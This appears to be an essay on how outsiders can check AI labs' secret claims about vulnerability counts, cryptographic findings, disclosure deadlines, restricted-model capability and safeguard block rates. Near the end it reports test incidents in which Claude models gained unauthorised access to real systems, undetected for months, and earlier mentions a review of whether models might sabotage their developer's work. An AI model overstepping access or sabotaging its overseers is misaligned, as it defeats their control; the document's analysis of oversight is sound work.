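5. The auditor publishes the method, the number of lines drawn, the number that failed and the resulting error rate, without naming any product.

Partners seal their lists before the lottery picks which lines the auditor will check. Otherwise, they could tidy up those lines and leave the rest. The lottery also protects the auditor from accusations that it chose easy cases. The lists can stay with the partners, so the audit doesn't create one large file of flaws for an attacker to steal.

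A partner may be unable or unwilling to show evidence for some lines. Suppose the auditor draws 100 lines, confirms 85 and gets no evidence for the other 15. The error rate in the sample could then be anything from 0% to 15%, and the auditor should publish both figures. Otherwise a partner could improve its result by withholding evidence for its worst lines.

Large partners would dominate a simple draw. If three companies had supplied 100,000 of the 129,000 flaws, about 78 of the 100 lines would come from them, and a partner with 500 flaws would probably have none. Such a draw is fine for testing the total, but to learn whether smaller partners keep good records, the auditor would have to draw extra lines from each of them and report those separately.

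A small random sample of entries would rarely reveal duplicates. Suppose 12,900 of the 129,000 entries form 6,450 pairs in which two partners list the same flaw. The chance that a random 100 entries include both halves of any pair is about 1 in 260. The auditor therefore has to ask the other partners to search their full lists for each flaw it draws. This step is unnecessary for flaws in a company's own private code.

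The audit would cost little compared with the program. Even if a specialist took a full day to check each flaw, at $2,000 a day, checking 100 flaws would cost $200,000, or 0.2% of the $100 million in usage credits that Anthropic committed at the launch. Anthropic could pay for the audit, but the partners or an outside body should choose the auditor, and the contract should require the auditor to publish its findings, whatever they are.

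A perfect audit result would show that the listed flaws were real, but not that partners who ignored the survey had found as many, so it wouldn't support Anthropic's estimate that the true impact is at least five times higher. The auditor might also be unable to tell whether Mythos Preview found a flaw or an engineer found it and used the model to write the report.

### AI auditing bodies

Nobody yet routinely audits AI labs in this way, but a few organisations are working on related problems. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, works on standards for auditors and doesn't plan to audit labs itself. Its 2026 proposals set out four assurance levels. AVERI recommends the first, which is close to the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI in general. The second, which would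 require deeper access for auditors, is a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

AVERI mainly wants to know whether a company manages the risks of its models well, which is much harder to judge than whether a list of flaws is accurate. A company might find it easier to begin by having the list audited. Auditors would get practice in handling a lab's secrets, and they could quickly settle any disagreement about whether a particular program crashes.

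METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has reviewed labs' risk reports. In October 2025 it published a review of an Anthropic report on whether the company's models might sabotage its work. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was very low, but explained where it found the reasoning weak. It doesn't take payment from labs for such reviews, although it accepts free model access and computing credits.

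METR does well on payment and publication, but the lab still largely decides what METR sees, and a review of a written argument can miss facts that the lab left out. A reviewer like METR is still valuable for a secretive program because it can read the passages that the lab removes from the public version of its report and tell readers whether they would have changed the conclusion.

### Penalties for false statements

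An attestation is worth more if lying to the reviewer, or to the public, is illegal. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits developers of the most advanced AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models. It also bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

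SB 53 probably wouldn't cover an inflated count of software flaws. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A claim that a model is too dangerous to release might qualify, but a claim that partners found 129,000 flaws describes the program's benefits, so a prosecutor would have to argue that it misled people about the danger. The fine is also tiny for a company valued at about $2 trillion. The law's whistleblower protections may matter more, because employees are often the only people who know that a statement is false. The law doesn't require an independent audit.

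The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has wider powers because it can act against almost any business that deceives its customers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. A subpoena doesn't show that anyone has broken the law, and the agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, which is different from investigating vulnerability counts.

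The FTC can demand records that a voluntary auditor could only request, so in principle it could read the partner survey itself. But it usually keeps its investigations confidential, and if it finds nothing wrong, the public may never learn what it examined. For a first deceptive statement, it can usually get an order against the company but not a fine.

Since Anthropic went public in November, investors have also been able to sue it over false statements that affect the share price. They would have to show that the company knew its figure was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the figure would have mattered to a reasonable investor. These laws make deliberate lies risky but do little about a vague total, because nobody can prove that a number is false until somebody has defined what it counts.

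### The December 2026 cryptography statement

The hardest case so far arose in December 2026, when almost nobody could examine the secret behind the labs' central claim. In a joint statement with OpenAI posted on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The labs named no algorithm, withheld their methods and declined to give exact dates for the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers.

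The first public statements came from government agencies. On 2 December the NSA, the US agency for code-breaking and communications security, and two other US bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that he would not identify the algorithms.

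The NCSC doesn't work for either lab, so it does well on the question of who chose and paid it. It had some stake in the news, which Whitehouse used to tell organisations that the NCSC's deadlines for adopting the new standards "aren't optional". But the NCSC also told the public not to worry about their bank accounts, which an agency trying to frighten people would be unlikely to do, and it left its timetable unchanged.

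It's less clear what the NCSC had seen. Martin reports that it learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Its mathematicians may have checked the attack line by line, or the agency may have relied on the Americans' assessment. If it relied on their assessment, the British and American confirmations aren't independent, and a mistake by the NSA would appear in both.

The public can fairly conclude that an algorithm now in use has a real and previously unknown weakness. A senior official said so without qualification, and he would be very embarrassed if the details later showed otherwise. When journalists asked who had found the weakness, he referred them to the NSA. He did not confirm three claims that the labs made in their statement two days later: that AI models had found it, that Anthropic and OpenAI had each done so separately, and that there was more than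 one weakness. For those claims the public has to rely on the US government and the labs, which had consulted each other closely about what to disclose.

The confirmation also gives little idea of how serious the weakness is. Breaking a key on a common 256-bit elliptic curve, one of the main tools of internet encryption, should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. A method that took 2¹⁰⁰ would be a major discovery but still far too slow to use, while one that took 2⁶⁰ would let a well-funded attacker read real messages. A cryptographer could call either a new and valid weakness. Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to be able to use the discovery and called it "the domain of national security", which hints that an attack would need a lot of computing power but doesn't confirm it.

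Official descriptions of the danger differed in tone. The three US agencies, in consultation with the companies, assessed that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". That wording does not rule out an immediate threat to a few targets. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a separate release in which the NSA wrote that the discoveries, taken together with quantum computing, posed "a significant threat", and that adversaries were already storing encrypted data to read later. Both descriptions can be true, but read alone, they give very different impressions.

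#### Experts guess at the missing details

Specialists tried to infer the rest from the advisory's wording. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and that the older RSA method might do as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, drew less confident conclusions from the same list of algorithms. The NSA's earlier guidance already preferred the larger curve and longer RSA keys that Valsorda took as a clue, so the list might have looked the same without any new attack. Hurst thought the public wording couldn't show which interpretation was right.

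Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had been briefed. In posts quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he called the matter "a big deal", said he couldn't give all the details yet, and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. His advice may have been a leak or just caution. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256, a widely used curve, was broken. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

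Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understood that the experts who knew the details had promised to keep them secret, and that anyone who spoke out risked losing access to the biggest event of their career. The answer to the fourth question is therefore about as bad as it can be, because the best-informed people are the least free to speak. It may get worse, since Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, relays a Reuters report that the NSA is considering rules that could require security clearances for AI work on cryptography and give the agency a first look at findings. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work, according to the same report.

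*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the week of mixed messages that followed, when even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger and cryptocurrency prices plunged. Part of the problem was that Anthropic had published an unrelated theoretical attack on the new standards two days before the NSA's warning, and many people confused the two.

#### Two more open approaches

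Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described weaknesses in two named algorithms, a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026) reports that HAWK's own designers confirmed the HAWK finding and withdrew the scheme from the US standards process. Because they had a strong incentive to find any mistake in the attack, their confirmation is about as strong as an attestation can be. Publishing the attack did not harm the public, because no production system used HAWK.

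Outsiders could also test the HAWK attack directly. For the smallest test version of the scheme, the attack cut the work of recovering a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, so it ran in a few hours. As the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out, anyone with the code can check that it recovers keys. The AES result was a subtler reduction in the work required for an attack too slow to run, so experts had to check the argument itself. A computer-checked proof can help, but a human expert still has to confirm that the theorem the computer checked is the one the lab claims.

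Google tried to avoid relying on reviewers in March 2026, when it claimed that a quantum computer could break a form of elliptic curve encryption with only 1,175 logical qubits, at most a twentieth of what experts had expected. It kept the method secret but published a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that lets others verify that a claim is true without learning why. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that a team led by Keegan Ryan showed the first version could also "prove" false claims, including that the encryption could be broken without any operations of an essential type. Google corrected the proof in mid-April, but the algorithm had stayed secret for only a few days.

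Even a flawed proof is easier for outsiders to check than an attestation. Ryan's team could find the error because Google had published the proof, whereas nobody outside can look for errors in a classified briefing. But anyone who publishes a zero-knowledge proof has to state what it proves. Google named the type of encryption and the size of the computer, and in December the two labs weren't willing to disclose that much.

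The labs could still have given the public more evidence. Each lab could have had an outside service timestamp a hash of its findings, which would later show whether the two discoveries were as independent as the labs say. With the government's agreement, they could also have asked a few academic cryptographers to read the work and publicly answer a fixed set of questions: whether the attack needs a quantum computer, whether they had checked the mathematics themselves, and which questions the labs or the government had forbidden them to answer. The last answer would have shown readers how much the reviewers were withholding, without pointing an attacker to any algorithm.

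In the statement, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to move their own systems to the new encryption standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Outsiders will be able to check part of this without anyone's permission, because anyone who connects to the labs' public websites can see which encryption the sites offer, though not what the labs use internally. If the public sites haven't moved by July 2027, people will have good reason to ask how seriously the labs took their own warning.

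## Delayed full release

Outsiders need auditors and briefed experts mostly while a lab is keeping the details of its findings secret. Once the lab publishes those details, anyone with the skill can check them. The case for publishing late instead of never goes like this:

1. The details of a flaw help attackers for as long as many users haven't installed a patch.
2. This danger falls with time, as users update.
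3. A lab therefore needs secrecy only for a while, and can owe the public the full record on a date.

### How long secrecy helps

How much the details of a flaw help an attacker depends on how hard it is to turn them into a working attack. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products, has published some flaws before they were fixed. Google Project Zero (2019) argues that publishing a few of these makes little difference, because a typical report covers only one part of an attack, and anyone able to build the rest could find other flaws to use.

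That argument is weaker in 2026, because an attacker with a model like Mythos Preview would need much less skill to use a published description. The number of unpatched flaws is also much larger. By July 2025, Project Zero had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch, whereas more than 4,000 of the flaws Anthropic has reported have no patch that it knows of.

Once there is a patch, the danger falls with time, but not to zero, because some devices never get updates. A lab that waited until every device was safe would therefore never publish. Suppose 10% of devices never get updates, and half of the other unpatched devices install the patch every 15 days. About 33% of devices are still exposed after 30 days, 21% after 45 days and 11% after 90 days. Waiting another 90 days would protect only about 1% more.

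Users may also have to wait for a patch that already exists, because the maker of a chip or shared code has fixed a flaw but the companies that use the chip or code in their products haven't passed the fix on. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, calls this the "upstream patch gap". Google Project Zero (2025) lists a Samsung fix dated 7 October, which the first phone known to have received it got on 28 October. If a lab published the details 30 days after the fix, that phone's owner would have had nine days to install it.

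Secrecy protects users less once the patch is public, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. Project Zero considers a public source code patch usually equivalent to disclosure, even if nobody has labelled it as a security fix. For open-source software, delaying full release after the patch mostly hinders attackers who wouldn't bother to study the code. This gives users some protection, but the protection is limited enough to be a reason to keep the delay short.

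Time alone doesn't make an unpatched flaw safer to publish. Deadlines for unpatched flaws are justified instead by the pressure they put on whoever has to write the fix. According to Project Zero, before it set deadlines, many fixes took more than six months and some never came. One vendor later responded 40% faster.

Pressure from a disclosure deadline works on a company with a paid security team, but it may do little to speed up a volunteer who already has more reports than they can handle. Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported by May still had no known patch in November, so if Anthropic had kept strictly to its 90-day deadline, it would have had to publish many flaws that users could do little about.

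But keeping quiet is risky too, because others may find the same flaw, as the six separate reports of one OpenSSL flaw show.

### Anthropic's old and new deadlines

On 16 November, Anthropic gave rediscovery as its main reason for shortening its deadlines. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also points out that models can now help to write fixes. The new deadlines apply to flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, and earlier reports keep the old ones.

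| | Reported before 2027 | Reported from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for high- and critical-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Wait after a patch before publishing full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Wait before contacting an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Deadline for flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

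These are targets, and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lists many exceptions. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, or seven more if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic can lengthen the wait after a patch if it is unusually hard to install, or shorten the wait if the details are already public. When a flaw affects many projects, Anthropic aims to give all of them the information they need first. It can also depart from the deadlines for a "compelling security-related reason" or in extenuating circumstances. For flaws in an internet standard or in software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, it will agree on a timetable with the vendor.

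In June, Garrity pointed out an apparent contradiction in the old policy. Anthropic aimed to share details after 90 days or when a patch came out, whichever was first, but also to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The new policy has the same two sentences with shorter periods. Anthropic probably means a brief notice first and a full explanation later, but it doesn't define either, or say whether the wait after a patch can run past the deadline. By contrast, if a vendor fixes a flaw by Project Zero's 90-day deadline, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so on day 120 at the latest.

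A real case shows how much difference the new deadlines could make. Google Project Zero reported a flaw in Samsung's image-decoding software on 25 June 2026, and Samsung fixed it 75 days later, on 8 September (Google Project Zero, 2026). Suppose Anthropic had reported this flaw and it was high severity.

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 25 June | 25 June |
| Deadline | 23 September | 25 July |
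| Deadline with a 14-day extension | 7 October | 8 August |
| Samsung's fix | 8 September | 8 September |
| Full technical details due | 23 October | 25 July, or 8 August with the extension |

Under the old policy, users would have had 45 days to install the fix before the full details came out, if the wait can run past the deadline. Under the new one, Anthropic could have published the flaw 45 days before there was a fix. With less time, Samsung might have worked faster. If it had fixed the flaw on 20 July, full details would have been due on 19 August.

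Most vendors would have to speed up a lot. By 3 November, 85 of the reports on Project Zero's 2026 page were closed or more than 30 days old. Vendors had closed only 19 of them (22%) within 30 days. Many of these vendors are large companies, such as Apple and Samsung.

The new policy also gives maintainers a reason to rate flaws as less severe, because a medium rating gives them 15 more days and Anthropic generally defers to their rating. In September, maintainers were already rating only about half of Claude's high and critical findings as high or critical.

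The new deadlines don't cover findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic didn't say which deadline applies to them. These findings could make up most of Anthropic's work, since by November it had sent most of its reports without an outside firm's review.

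The period also starts only when Anthropic sends the report, so a confirmed flaw waiting in Anthropic's queue has no deadline, although an attacker could find it in the meantime. A second limit, on the time between confirming a flaw and reporting it, would give these flaws a deadline too. When the maintainer cannot handle more reports, Anthropic could publish how many flaws it is holding back for that reason.

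### Overdue findings

On 9 June, Garrity counted ten findings on Anthropic's ledger that were still sealed after the 90-day deadline. Another 168 would reach the deadline within 30 days, a period he called the real test of the ledger.

But Garrity found that Anthropic left the ledger unchanged until its bulk update around the beginning of September, so if the 168 deadlines still applied, Anthropic missed them in the ledger. Some maintainers may have had extensions or released patches that changed the date, but outsiders couldn't tell.

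In its November announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that it still hadn't published some high- and critical-severity flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier. It gave the maintainers another 30 days. It didn't say how many flaws were overdue, but the number could be in the hundreds. In May, 455 of the high- and critical-severity flaws it had reported were still unpatched, and the deadline for the last of them passed on 20 August. Later patches and duplicates will have reduced that number, perhaps by a lot. Anthropic also didn't mention overdue medium- and low-severity flaws, which had the same 90-day deadline.

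Anthropic may have had a good reason for the delay, since publishing hundreds of flaws in software run by exhausted volunteers could have badly hurt the software's users. But as Zorz points out, Anthropic has already missed a 90-day deadline for these flaws, and its new deadline for serious flaws is only 30 days. Outsiders have little reason to expect it to meet the shorter deadline.

The extra time ends around 16 December, but Anthropic also refers to its policy from 1 January, so it may publish the reports a little later. If it publishes 80, for example, readers won't be able to tell whether those are all of the reports or only a quarter of them.

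Anthropic could let anyone count the overdue findings, without naming any project, by adding the report date and current deadline to each sealed entry. According to its dashboard's About page, a sealed entry shows the discovery date once Anthropic has sent the report, but the deadline depends on the report date.

More frequent updates would help too. Anthropic updated the dashboard on 2 October and 2 November, so a finding due for release on 3 November might not have appeared until December. With a 30-day deadline, monthly updates can almost double the wait.

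### The report promised within 90 days

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April, it promised to report publicly within 90 days, by 6 July. The report would cover what the company had learned, "as well as the vulnerabilities fixed and improvements made that can be disclosed".

On 22 May, halfway to the deadline, Anthropic published the update that gave the partners' total and its own open-source figures. It also included a few examples and advice to software makers to release patches faster. It identified only one flaw by its CVE number, the certificate flaw in wolfSSL.

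If this post was the promised report, Anthropic published it six weeks before the deadline. But Anthropic called it "an initial update", and no fuller report seems to have followed by 6 July. The post included very little about which flaws the partners had fixed, which was probably what outsiders most wanted to know.

Anthropic's promise covered only what "can be disclosed", and Anthropic decides what that is, so it would be hard to accuse the company of breaking it. Outsiders could check that something had appeared by 6 July, but not whether it contained enough. A promise to publish the number of flaws each partner had fixed, for example, would have been much easier to check.

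### Project Zero's early notices

On 29 July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each flaw within about a week of reporting it. The notice gives the vendor, the product, the report date and the date the 90-day deadline expires, but no technical details. Google also applies the policy to Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind.

Willis explains that the notices are mainly meant to shorten the upstream patch gap. A phone maker that sees a notice about a chip it uses can ask the chip's maker for the fix instead of waiting to hear about it. The notices also let the public follow how long a fix takes to reach users.

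One objection is that a notice tells attackers where to look. Willis replies that it is "an alert, not a blueprint", and that everyone already knows complex software has flaws. This is convincing for a product as big as Windows, but less so for a small open-source project that makes only a few changes a week. An attacker who knows a report has just arrived could read every new change and might recognise the fix before users have it. The attacker could also run an AI model on the project to look for the flaw. For small projects, a lab could publish the dates without the project's name.

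Willis concedes that the notices may also bring unwelcome attention to vendors that supply their software directly to users, with no other company needed to pass on the fix. He thinks the benefit of a simple rule for everyone outweighs that drawback. One commenter in *Policy and Disclosure*, a Hacker News discussion of the trial, welcomed it as a big-company version of security researchers' old habit of publicly naming the affected product and posting a hash of their report.

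By 3 November 2026, Project Zero's page for the year listed 107 reports. Vendors had closed 57 of them, including 54 within 90 days. Another 44 were still open but within the deadline, and six were overdue. Five of the overdue reports were about Google's own Android and Pixel products, and Project Zero had reported two of those flaws on 17 March, 231 days earlier. In 2025, three flaws in BigWave, another Google product, took about 200 days to fix. Without the notices, outsiders would have had trouble finding out that Google was missing its own team's deadline.

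There is much less evidence that the notices speed up updates. For 46 of the 57 closed reports, the date the first user's device received the fix is "Unknown". For the other 11, it's the same as the date of the fix, but these involve products such as Windows and Chrome's V8 engine, whose makers can send updates straight to users. These cases therefore provide no evidence about the gap Project Zero wanted to shorten.

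### A fixed date or the lab's judgement

In May, Anthropic promised "much more detail" once patches are "widely deployed", but it gave no date. Anthropic decides what "widely" means, and because some devices never get updates, it could reasonably say for years that the condition hasn't been met. If it had set a date, anyone could check whether it had published the details by then.

Fixed dates can do harm, though. One Project Zero deadline expired two days before a vendor's scheduled monthly patch, which is partly why Project Zero now allows a 14-day extension. It may not yet be possible to name a safe release date for the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding.

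Project Zero shows that a deadline can still work with some exceptions. It has listed every case in which Google extended a deadline beyond the usual rules, with the number of days for each. There were ten such cases out of 2,103 at the time of the count. The longest was 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in computer processors. Readers can see that the exceptions are rare and judge whether each was reasonable. Anthropic reserves the right to make similar exceptions, but promises only to communicate them "as appropriate".

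If promising a fixed release date would be too risky, a lab could promise a review date instead. On that date, it would have to either publish the details or explain why it still can't and set the next review date. This would be weaker than a deadline, but outsiders could at least check whether the lab had published or given an explanation on time.

The Glasswing partners have no set date for publishing their findings. In May, Anthropic allowed them to share the findings more widely but let each partner decide what to publish, so a partner can publish nothing without breaking a promise. Tech Brew thought the change could signal a wave of disclosures.

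A lab should also set a calendar date for releasing the full record, rather than promising it "at the end of the program", because it may never be clear when the program has ended. In October, Glasswing became part of the Cyber Verification Program and its members kept their access, so people could argue about whether Glasswing had ended.

### What a lab could publish, and when

Different parts of the record become safe to release at different times, so a lab can publish some of them before the slowest patch is out.

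| When | What to publish | What to keep back |
|---|---|---|
| With each new total | Definitions, denominators, survey response rates, and the report date and deadline of each sealed finding | Technical details and the names of small projects |
| 30 days after a patch | The full report, the fix, the severity ratings, the model and all the dates | Exploit code, if the patch is unusually hard to install |
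| At the deadline, if there is no patch | The product, the affected versions and how users can protect themselves | Exploit code and, where possible, the exact location of the flaw |
| 30 days after a reviewer rejects a finding | The full finding and the reason for rejecting it | Nothing, unless the flaw turns out to be real |
| On a fixed date each year | The final status of every finding, partner totals and a list of extensions | Details of unpatched flaws, with a count and the reasons |

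By November, the six outside firms had rejected 367 candidates. Anthropic could publish all of them so that readers can see what kinds of mistakes the model makes and whether the firms apply the same standard. Similarly, when a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the report with its own assessment of the vendor's response, and it believes that vendors have judged its reports more carefully as a result. A reviewer may have rejected a real flaw, so the 30-day wait gives the maintainer a chance to notice it before attackers do.

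Partner totals don't need to be delayed for security reasons, since an attacker learns almost nothing from knowing that a bank confirmed 700 flaws last spring. A partner may still worry about its reputation, which is a reason to publish the totals as ranges. The details of a flaw do need a delay if it is in a product that customers have to update. If the flaw was in a service that runs only on the partner's own servers, the fix protects every user at once, so there is much less reason to keep the flaw secret afterwards.

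Anthropic could choose 30 June 2027 as the full release date for its 2026 findings. The last reports under the old policy will go out by 31 December 2026, and their 90-day deadline will expire by 31 March. Even with a 14-day extension and a 45-day wait after a patch, the full details would be due by 29 May. Any finding still sealed on 30 June would be an exception, which Anthropic could list with the reason.

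## Claims that leave no public record

A lab can eventually publish a flaw because it is in a program others can examine. Labs also make claims about how good a restricted model is, how well its safeguards work, and what users and staff have or haven't done with it. These claims leave no patch or CVE record, so outsiders need other ways to test them.

### Is Mythos better than public models?

Restricting a model makes most sense if it can do things that attackers can't already do with a public one. In May, Anthropic cited evidence, mostly from outside testers, that Mythos Preview can. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its cyber ranges, which simulate attacks with many steps. XBOW, a security company, called it a "significant step up over all existing models" on a test of attacking websites. It also ranked first on ExploitBench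 and ExploitGym, two academic benchmarks that measure how well models build exploits.

These results are better evidence than Anthropic's own tests would be, but they mostly measure skill at attacking, whereas Glasswing's headline figures count flaws found. They are also not fully independent, because Anthropic supported the development of both benchmarks. If a benchmark's tasks are public, outsiders can run the public models on them. If they get the published scores, they have more reason to believe the restricted model's score.

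The partners' reports are weaker evidence. Palo Alto Networks, for example, put out a release with more than five times its usual number of patches. The company fixed more flaws, but it may also have searched harder than before.

Schneier gave no data for his denial that Mythos is better at finding flaws, but others have tried to reproduce Anthropic's best-known findings with public models, and flyingpenguin lists several attempts:

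- AISLE reported that eight out of eight freely downloadable models detected the FreeBSD flaw CVE-2026-4747. One of them cost $0.11 per million tokens (short pieces of text), whereas Mythos Preview costs $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output.
- A researcher called clearbluejar recovered the same flaw with two downloadable models on a single consumer graphics card.
- The firm Calif.io built a working exploit for it in about four hours with Claude Opus 4.6, an older public model.
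- Niels Provos, who wrote the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998, found that flaw with public models. He also found some flaws that nobody had known about.

flyingpenguin is openly hostile to Anthropic and sometimes careless with figures. It sets the 75 fixes for serious flaws against all 23,019 candidates, for instance. But the reproductions are the work of other people, and they deserve an answer.

Most of them concern flaws that Anthropic had already announced, and finding a known flaw is much easier than finding a new one. Suppose a model detects a flaw in one run out of ten. Someone who already knows about the flaw can run the model 20 times and has an 88% chance of seeing it detected at least once. Someone searching for unknown flaws wouldn't know which of the 20 reports to believe.

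Showing the model the relevant code makes the task easier still. Suppose a project has 10,000 functions (small blocks of code), five of them faulty, and a model catches 90% of faulty functions but also wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. The model looks excellent when shown only a faulty function. When it checks the whole project, it finds four or five real flaws and raises about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its reports are right. flyingpenguin doesn't say how much code AISLE's eight models saw, or how often they flagged sound code. A simple control is to run the same models on the patched version, because a model that still reports the flaw there hasn't really detected it.

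The new flaws Provos found are harder to dismiss, because he couldn't have known where they were. He concluded that finding flaws depends mainly on how the surrounding software directs the model. Anthropic conceded part of this in May, when it wrote that many public models "can already find large numbers of software vulnerabilities", though not the most sophisticated ones, and that they are worse at exploiting them. So the two sides mainly disagree about how large Mythos's advantage is and whether it goes beyond exploits.

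#### A fair test

A fair test would use code newer than either model's training data, from projects that an outside body picks at random. Both models would use the same scanning software. Reviewers would then judge all the reports together, without knowing which model wrote each one.

The test should also vary the scanning software. Suppose a public model finds 10 flaws and Mythos finds 12 with simple software, and they find 30 and 36 with better software. That result would support Provos, because the better software tripled both totals while the better model added only a fifth. If the public model found 10 with either software, and Mythos found 40, the result would support Anthropic.

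Comparisons between models also need a carefully chosen budget, because Mythos Preview costs about five times as much per token as Anthropic's public Opus model. If Mythos finds 12 flaws and Opus finds five with the same number of tokens, Mythos is the stronger model. But the same money would buy about five times as much searching with Opus, and if Opus then found 15 flaws, it would be the better buy. The most useful number for deciding whether to restrict access is how many flaws Mythos finds that a public model misses even with a large budget, since an attacker couldn't otherwise find those.

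Outsiders could run a weaker version without access to Mythos. Anthropic would name 50 large open-source projects it had scanned, and give the version it scanned and the amount it spent on each. Attackers would learn very little from the names of 50 famous projects. Researchers would scan the same versions with public models and publish a hash of all their candidate flaws before Anthropic revealed its own findings. They could later count how many of the flaws Mythos found had also been found by the public models, and how many false reports those models had produced.

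#### What wider access has changed

Since August, any business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan has been able to scan its own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security. Customers can compare the results with those of a rival tool, but this compares products rather than models, because they receive only the findings and Anthropic controls the scanning software. The Cyber Verification Program allows a closer comparison, since Anthropic says independent researchers in its lowest tier can use both Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

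No public head-to-head test of the kind described above seems to have appeared yet, but there are signs that any lead is temporary. Anthropic shortened its disclosure deadlines because of the growing risk of rediscovery. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post by a security blogger on rud.is, also argues that the freely available GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5, though only as an opinion. Even if public models have caught up, Anthropic may have been right in April, so a claim that a restricted model is better needs a date and a list of the models it beat.

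### Testing the safeguards

When Anthropic expanded the Cyber Verification Program in October, it published a test of the safeguards at different levels of access. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 the 50 tasks of a benchmark called CyScenarioBench. The Hacker News reports these results:

| Access | Tasks blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the program | 50 of 50, all on the first prompt | None |
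| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | Not given |
| Red Team Access | None | 34 of 50 |

The model also completed 34 tasks with no safeguards. So the safeguards in the Red Team tier didn't hinder authorised testers on these tasks, and they wouldn't have stopped an impostor either. Protection in that tier depends on whom Anthropic admits and how closely it watches them.

The Defense figure is imprecise. Even if the 50 tasks were a random sample of what attackers might try, four unblocked tasks would be compatible with a true unblocked share anywhere from 2% to 19%. The result also depends on how hard the testers tried, since a determined attacker would reword a blocked request or split it into innocent-looking parts.

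A high block rate can also mean that the filter blocks too much. A filter that blocked everything, including the malware analysis that the Defense tier is for, would score 50 out of 50 on this test. Anthropic would also need to publish the share of legitimate defensive tasks that the filter wrongly blocks.

An outsider would need four things to repeat the test: the tasks, what counted as a block, the number of attempts allowed, and the date of the original test, since Anthropic can change its filters at any time. Anthropic could give the tasks to a body such as AISI if publishing them would help attackers. Anyone with an ordinary account could test the outermost level, provided Anthropic promised in writing not to ban them for doing so.

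A useful report on the Red Team tier would include at least how many organisations applied and how many Anthropic refused or later removed. But these counts wouldn't show whether Anthropic refused the right ones. With the agreement of a few senior people at Anthropic, an outside body could test this by submitting 20 fake applications and reporting how many were accepted.

### Claims that nothing happened

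A claim that nobody misused a model is only as reliable as the lab's monitoring. If the monitoring catches 90% of cases, it would almost always catch at least one out of ten. If it catches 10%, there is a 35% chance that it would miss all ten, and the lab could honestly report that it found none.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of its cases involved the Mythos models or their public Fable versions. That was a case of distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that no approved user misused Mythos, because Anthropic chose the cases and could include only those it had detected.

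Anthropic's record on detecting incidents in its own tests is mixed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic writes that on 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside firm had misconfigured the test environment, leaving it connected to the internet. US congressman Greg Casar wrote that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months. He asked twice whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, the security firm involved, had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July. According to his second letter, Anthropic's reply to the first didn't address the question.

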